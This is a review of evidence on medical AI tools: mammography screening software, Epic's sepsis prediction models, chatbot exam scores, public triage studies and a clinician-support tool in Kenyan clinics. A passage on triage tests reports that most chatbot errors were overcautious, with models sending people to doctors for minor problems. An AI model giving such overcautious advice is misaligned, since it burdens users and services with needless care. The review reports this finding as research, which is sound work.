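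Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a difference of 65. If the groups began with similar numbers of cancers, then, apart from chance, about 65 cancers in the standard group were still undetected after two years. Some of these will appear at the next screening or later, and for those the AI group gained from earlier treatment. Others may never cause trouble. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not invaded nearby tissue). An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets this as a sign of real benefit, but notes that the drop in interval cancers was not significant. Later screening rounds should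 show how many of the 65 are eventually found in the standard group.

Even interval cancers are a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, deaths from breast cancer. A trial that waited for deaths would take many more years, and by then the software would be long out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which has already been updated, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score, which in MASAI meant that a second radiologist read the mammogram, to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks harmless or mildly helpful, but it changes which mammograms get a second reading, and nobody has repeated the trial with it.

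### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, released a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on in software they already owned.

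In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, testing the finished system on records from their own hospital, which had played no part in building it. *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) summarizes the results. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Twelve percent of alerts were right, so staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would need 109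 assessments per case if they reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis developing within the next four hours.

The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63, lower than Epic's figures. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its starting time at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but the Michigan team thought its own definition of sepsis and its onset was closer to what a hospital needs.

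Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic has a fair point about the false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But a higher threshold would also have missed even more than 67% of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic added that the model would have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit if staff act on the alerts, but the model flagged 6,971 patients, so they would have assessed 38 for each of the 183.

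A second Michigan study, of 77,000 hospital patients, found that the model's performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection, so the model's warnings seem to have reflected doctors' own suspicions, as they appeared in the record. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

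### Version 2, and why hospitals differ

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had first adjusted the model to their own patients. It beat the original at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. To compare sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each that would catch 60% of the cases they analyzed.

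| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many cases of sepsis. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer cases in Michigan, where the hospital needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of them. The AUC is also a poor guide to the burden of false alarms. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

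The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour before they had a blood count. These made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases, which is the relevant figure for patients there.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognizing sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in the hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Specialist centers also treat sicker patients, whose records look abnormal whether or not they have sepsis. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses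 and more cancer patients.

The mix of patients can change the AUC even within one hospital group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in shadow deployment at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The hospitals recorded the model's scores for live patients without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but 68% of those visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to give a low score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones a doctor is likely to be unsure about, the AUC was 0.75.

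Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Two of the definitions, including Sepsis-3, count a case only if a clinician ordered tests or treatment for infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed doesn't count as a miss.

Version 2 relies much less than version 1 on doctors' existing suspicions. When Wong and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The Mass General Brigham results are more mixed. Removing scores from after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but removing those from after the first lactate test order, another early sign that a doctor is worried, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

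The least favorable results come from Tufts Medicine, near Boston, which ran version 2 without retraining it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method, which takes one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Nurses can't select scores this way during a stay because they don't know who will develop sepsis or when. When the researchers instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours to avoid overloading staff. When the researchers simulated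 this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

Both of the other teams found hour-by-hour AUCs well above 0.62, perhaps because their models were retrained locally or because the teams pooled scores from different times in the stay. A hospital can't tell why from the published papers. Retraining also means that each hospital runs a slightly different model, so it has to measure how well its own version performs.

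None of this shows whether patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the Epic model improves outcomes, a comparison of deaths before and after a hospital introduced the first version. They distrust it, partly because staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases without saving anyone. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

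### Could a chatbot have a trial like these?

The evidence for IDx-DR is convincing largely because, before seeing any results, the investigators settled on one version of the software, one kind of patient, one way of deciding who had the disease, and one threshold with a pass mark. The early evidence for the sepsis model was weak on the last three. An evaluation of the hospital's medication chatbot could also settle some of these in advance.

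A supplier could agree to freeze a language model and its settings for a trial. The model's replies would still vary from one run to the next, but the length of a trial is a bigger problem. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman enrolled to the results on interval cancers, and few suppliers or hospitals would want to keep a language model unchanged for that long.

The hospital could also define the population, such as adults who went home with a prescription in the past month, but it would have much less control over what they type. IDx-DR accepts four photographs from one type of camera, taken to a set pattern, and rejects any that are too poor to read. The chatbot accepts any sentence, and a filter that rejected unclear questions would turn away many of the patients who most need help.

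Above all, the chatbot lacks an agreed correct answer. Sepsis has written definitions that a computer can apply, although the AUC depends on which one the researchers choose. For a reply about ibuprofen and warfarin, the hospital would have to write a marking guide, have several pharmacists mark each reply independently, and report how often they disagreed. The Wisconsin graders also voted, but they had a severity scale that eye researchers had used in major trials for years.

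The chatbot doesn't produce a risk score, so the hospital can't set a threshold or calculate an AUC. The hospital can still set a pass mark, such as fewer than one dangerous reply in 1,000, as long as it does so before anyone reads the replies.

A randomized trial could avoid marking every reply. The hospital could randomly offer patients either the chatbot or the existing telephone line and count how many in each group later needed treatment for bleeding, just as the MASAI investigators could count interval cancers without deciding whether each mammogram had been read correctly. Researchers have already run a randomized trial of an LLM that advises clinicians in Kenya. Rare harms are hard to measure this way, though. Interval cancers affected fewer than two women in 1,000, and even with almost 106,000 women, MASAI did not establish whether AI support made them rarer. If serious bleeding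 were as rare among the chatbot's users, a trial of the same size would leave the same uncertainty.

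## Medical chatbots: exam scores and use by the public

When a hospital asks a supplier for evidence about a medical chatbot, the supplier will often say that the underlying model passes medical licensing exams. This is true, and GPT-4 could already do it in 2023. The usual test is MedQA, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam, with a pass mark of about 60%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA in September 2026, and all of them passed. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the highest.

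Passing a medical exam shows that a model can recall medical facts and apply them to a well-described case. The hospital's patients will often describe their cases badly, and they then have to decide what to do with the reply.

### What an exam score measures

A typical MedQA question describes one patient in a paragraph, asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and offers four answers, one of which is always right. The question writer has already selected the relevant findings and put them in medical terms.

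Chatbots do much better on medical exam questions when they can choose from a list of answers, which patients don't supply. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the list and had another LLM judge the free-text replies against the official answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models built specially for medicine fell furthest. Part of the drop probably comes from the wording of the questions, because "Which of the following is most likely?" can have several reasonable answers without the list.

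Contamination is a common worry about such scores, because the questions are public and widely copied, and a model may have seen them with their answers in its training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only a question's four answer choices and asking it to write the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, although a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive answers. Accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization probably explains little of the score. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of Poland's licensing exams. If models had memorized the older exams, signs of exposure should have been much weaker for the 2026 edition, and they were not. Neither check is conclusive, because companies rarely disclose their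 training data, but contamination looks like a smaller problem here than critics often assume.

Saturation is a stronger objection. A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA gets only about 67 questions wrong, and its score has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

Developers have moved to harder tests. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional uses realistic conversations, which models answer in prose and graders mark against criteria written by physicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the benchmark and ran the test on its own models. It also over-represented the hardest conversations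 by a factor of 3.5. This separates good models from better ones, but it means the score doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Exam questions also differ from the questions patients ask, and a model can sometimes answer exam questions without the skill they are meant to test. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers removed the images. The same models changed their answers after trivial changes to the wording.

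### The Oxford study: people asking chatbots for help

In autumn 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what might be wrong with them and where to seek care (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

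Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly relied on a search engine or their own knowledge.

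The models were good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario and the questions directly, but worse at choosing what to do.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

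Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which didn't use them, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which was about 43% of the time overall. The choice of action matters more for a patient's safety, since someone who calls an ambulance for a brain hemorrhage doesn't need to know its name.

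Information was lost when people described their symptoms and again when they chose among the model's suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario but in only about 69% of conversations with people, so in many conversations they had not received the information they needed. Of 30 sampled conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. When the model did name a relevant condition, the person left it out of the final answer at least half the time. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of which were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

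Some failures came from the models themselves. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. They also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people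 did.

The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each. A frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully and read the reply more carefully, so the study may underestimate how much a chatbot can help. But low effort is a poor explanation for the control group's better results, because those participants earned the same.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

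The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as poor insurance stood in the way of care. This gave 16 versions of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses in all. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

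- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms;
- B: get an appointment with a doctor in the coming weeks;
- C: be seen by a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours;
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately.

Only four of the 60 descriptions were clear emergencies, and they covered just two conditions: an asthma attack in a man whose inhaler had not helped after four uses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each description had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses, and the chatbot under-triaged in 33 of them. The failure rate was 88% for asthma (28 of 32) and 16% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32).

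The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The 64 responses are closer to two test cases than to 64 independent ones. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the chatbot missed no emergencies. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose.

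However, the chatbot failed consistently on asthma, and its explanations suggest why. In one, it called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the system recognizes classic emergencies but does badly when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop.

They also found a fault in the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a description of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results to the description. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so adding them should not have removed the banner.

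### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower replied that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The objection has some merit, because the prompt required a single-letter answer even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was generous because real patients leave out information.

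In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much the format matters. They ran the basic version of all 60 descriptions through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the wording and the form of the answer. The table gives the results for the same four emergencies.

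| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as a failure had told the patient to be seen the same day, and many also listed signs that would mean going straight to an emergency department. The four-level scale has no letter for "today", so the judges, which were also LLMs, had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and they chose the latter. Much of the 50% therefore comes from the scale. Prose answers don't always score worse than letters. In a different asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in only four of 25 when it had to give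 a letter.

The correct answer for the asthma patient is also in dispute. Three physicians on the original study independently labeled his case an emergency, citing clinical guidelines, and their paper says no experienced clinician would delay. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. Three opinions backed by guidelines probably outweigh one, but 28 of the 33 failures count as failures only if that label is correct.

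The repeat did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region, so it cannot show whether the product has improved. If only the basic versions are counted, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies in the original data.

A single-message test also ends the conversation before the model can get more information from the patient. About 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet reported, such as a blood sugar reading. A good triage nurse would ask for the reading and then decide. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend giving the model scripted answers to its questions before scoring its advice.

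### Accuracy and safety with retrieved documents

Hospitals often try to make a model more reliable by having a program retrieve relevant documents and add them to the question. The medication chatbot might receive the official leaflets for warfarin and ibuprofen this way. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested whether the added documents make answers safer as well as more accurate.

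The researchers gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers were high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly cause harm, delay or serious mismanagement. They also counted cases of "dangerous overconfidence", in which a model chose a high-risk wrong answer and its answers stayed largely the same over repeated runs.

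| Added to the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Documents from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

The comparison of the two searches is the clearest case of accuracy improving while safety got worse. The multi-step search was about two points more accurate than the single search, but it produced slightly more high-risk errors and raised dangerous overconfidence back to the level seen with no documents. A hospital that chose the more accurate search would therefore get more high-risk errors. Those errors would also be harder to catch, because asking the question again would usually give the same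 wrong answer.

Conflicting evidence had a similar effect. One distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

The paper's title overstates how far safety and accuracy diverge, though. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every row of the table, so safety mostly improved when accuracy did. The differences in high-risk errors are also small. The two searches differed by between one and two questions per model, and the distracting sentence added about two. The clinician's explanation helped most, but it is unavailable in practice because the clinician who wrote it already knew the answer.

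When given no documents, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 most dangerous questions, and 97% did on the worst one. A second LLM checking the first would therefore often share its mistakes on the questions where a check matters most.

### Are these results out of date?

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for more information. OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, and that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

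Independent triage tests show less progress. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 real descriptions of health problems that people had posted online. Accuracy did not rise overall with newer releases, and the best model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time. Most errors were overcautious, such as sending people to a doctor for problems that would clear up at home. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, 216 of 217 errors were overcautious. The set included only two emergencies, so the results show little about how often the models miss them.

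Two other tests included more emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), and that 97% of all errors were on the side of caution. In each of four model families, the newer and older models differed by at most two in the number of emergencies they recognized out of 28. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each.

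These tests measure the model's advice, and in most of them the model received a complete description of the case. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact the chatbot needed. A newer model can do better on such tests even if people still tell it too little or ignore its correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would benefit.

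There is good evidence that a chatbot can fix part of the problem by asking questions. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 28% more accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used the standard questions doctors learn and versions that chose their own. The plain version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not a new model, so better interviewing can help even without a more knowledgeable model.

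The accuracy figures come from the minority of users who reported a doctor's diagnosis, and they show only whether the chatbot's list included the right diagnosis, not whether the user believed it or went to the right place for care. In another Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians gave a structured chatbot and a plain one similarly high safety ratings. People who used the structured one before a medical appointment were more likely to say they felt prepared, though that does not necessarily mean they made better decisions.

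Newer systems therefore remain largely untested for the second loss in the Oxford study, between the chatbot's suggestion and the person's choice. A hospital could test for it in its own chatbot. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid its 1,298 participants less than £3,000 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more. The paper appeared about 16 months after the last conversation, but a hospital could use its own results without waiting for publication and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

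## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: clinical errors and patient outcomes

AI Consult advises clinicians rather than patients, which should avoid some of the losses in the Oxford study, because someone with medical training describes the case and decides what to do with the reply. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year's internship and often has no specialist to ask. Two large studies have tested the tool. The first found fewer errors in the officers' work, and the second, a randomized trial, did not show that patients did any better.

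### How AI Consult checks a visit

An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background of the medical record. Whenever an officer moves on from a section (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, with instructions that summarize local guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

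Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reproduce the record of a visit by a 17-month-old with diarrhea:

1. The officer notes that the child's vomiting has stopped, that watery stools began that morning, and that there is no fever or dehydration.
2. A stool test finds mucus but no blood or parasites.
3. The officer diagnoses gastroenteritis and prescribes rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites.
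4. AI Consult shows a red alert. It advises stopping the metronidazole, because nothing points to a parasite, and continuing with fluids and zinc.
5. The officer deletes the metronidazole and tells the mother to give fluids after every loose stool and keep breastfeeding.

The child avoided an unnecessary antibiotic, but the diarrhea would very probably have cleared up either way. A physician reviewing the notes would count one fewer treatment error, but a researcher who phoned the mother two weeks later would probably hear the same answer with or without the alert.

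Some alerts matter much more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect.

### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

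Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Korom and his co-authors compared 39,849 visits by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. (That is the paper's headline figure, but the two groups in its tables total 39,579.) They drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The physicians did not know which visits involved the tool, or that the study was about AI.

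The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions in the paper.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
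| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the result felt like a turning point to people who had waited years for evidence from real clinics.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten others worked for Penda. The blind rating is a good safeguard against bias, and the authors published their analysis code.

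The ratings are a bigger concern. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this tends to hide a difference rather than create one. But the raters saw only the notes, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so a clinician who had always asked about fever but now wrote the answer down would seem to have improved. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Fuller notes matter most when rating history-taking, which is also where errors fell most.

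The result also depended on a campaign by Penda's managers. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, told them how they ranked against their colleagues and appointed advocates for the tool at each clinic. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group.

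In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 39% of patients answered the call.

### The trial: treatment failure within 14 days

Four days after the first study ended, a different team began enrolling patients in a trial whose main outcome was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Randomizing patients instead would have made each officer switch the tool on and off all day, and what officers learned in one visit would have carried over to the next.

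The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Before enrollment began, PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, set out the aims in a protocol summary, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025).

"Treatment failure" meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. Two family physicians then judged each reported event.

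| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients hospitalized or dead | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures are rare, this is nearly the same as a 23% lower risk. Michigan Public reports the 23% decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, so readers of the two could think the results were opposite.

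The reversal probably arose because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, whereas at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose the failure rate is 4% without the tool and 3% with it at one clinic, and 1% and 0.8% at another, so that the tool helps at both. If three-quarters of the patients seen with the tool attend the first clinic and three-quarters of the others attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.45% with the tool and 1.75% without it. Comparing officers within clinics removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate, though it is still compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

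The officers without the tool may also have already learned from it. Penda's clinicians had used the earlier version in almost half of their consultations in the summer of 2024, and some of the officers in the control group had probably used the newer one a few weeks before the trial. Any lessons they remembered would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Notes, costs and safety in the trial

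A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they rated the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the results for the diagnosis and the completeness of the note were almost the same.

More specific measures of care did not improve. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in feverish patients, start treatment for high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these patient groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

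Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient (excluding the software, training and support), and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. The researchers had not planned the cost analysis in advance.

None of the hospitalizations or deaths among the 4,693 patients appeared to be due to the tool. By the zero-failure bound, that result is compatible with one serious harm in about 1,560 patients, or roughly 260 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues accept that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and did not establish that care is equally safe with and without the tool.

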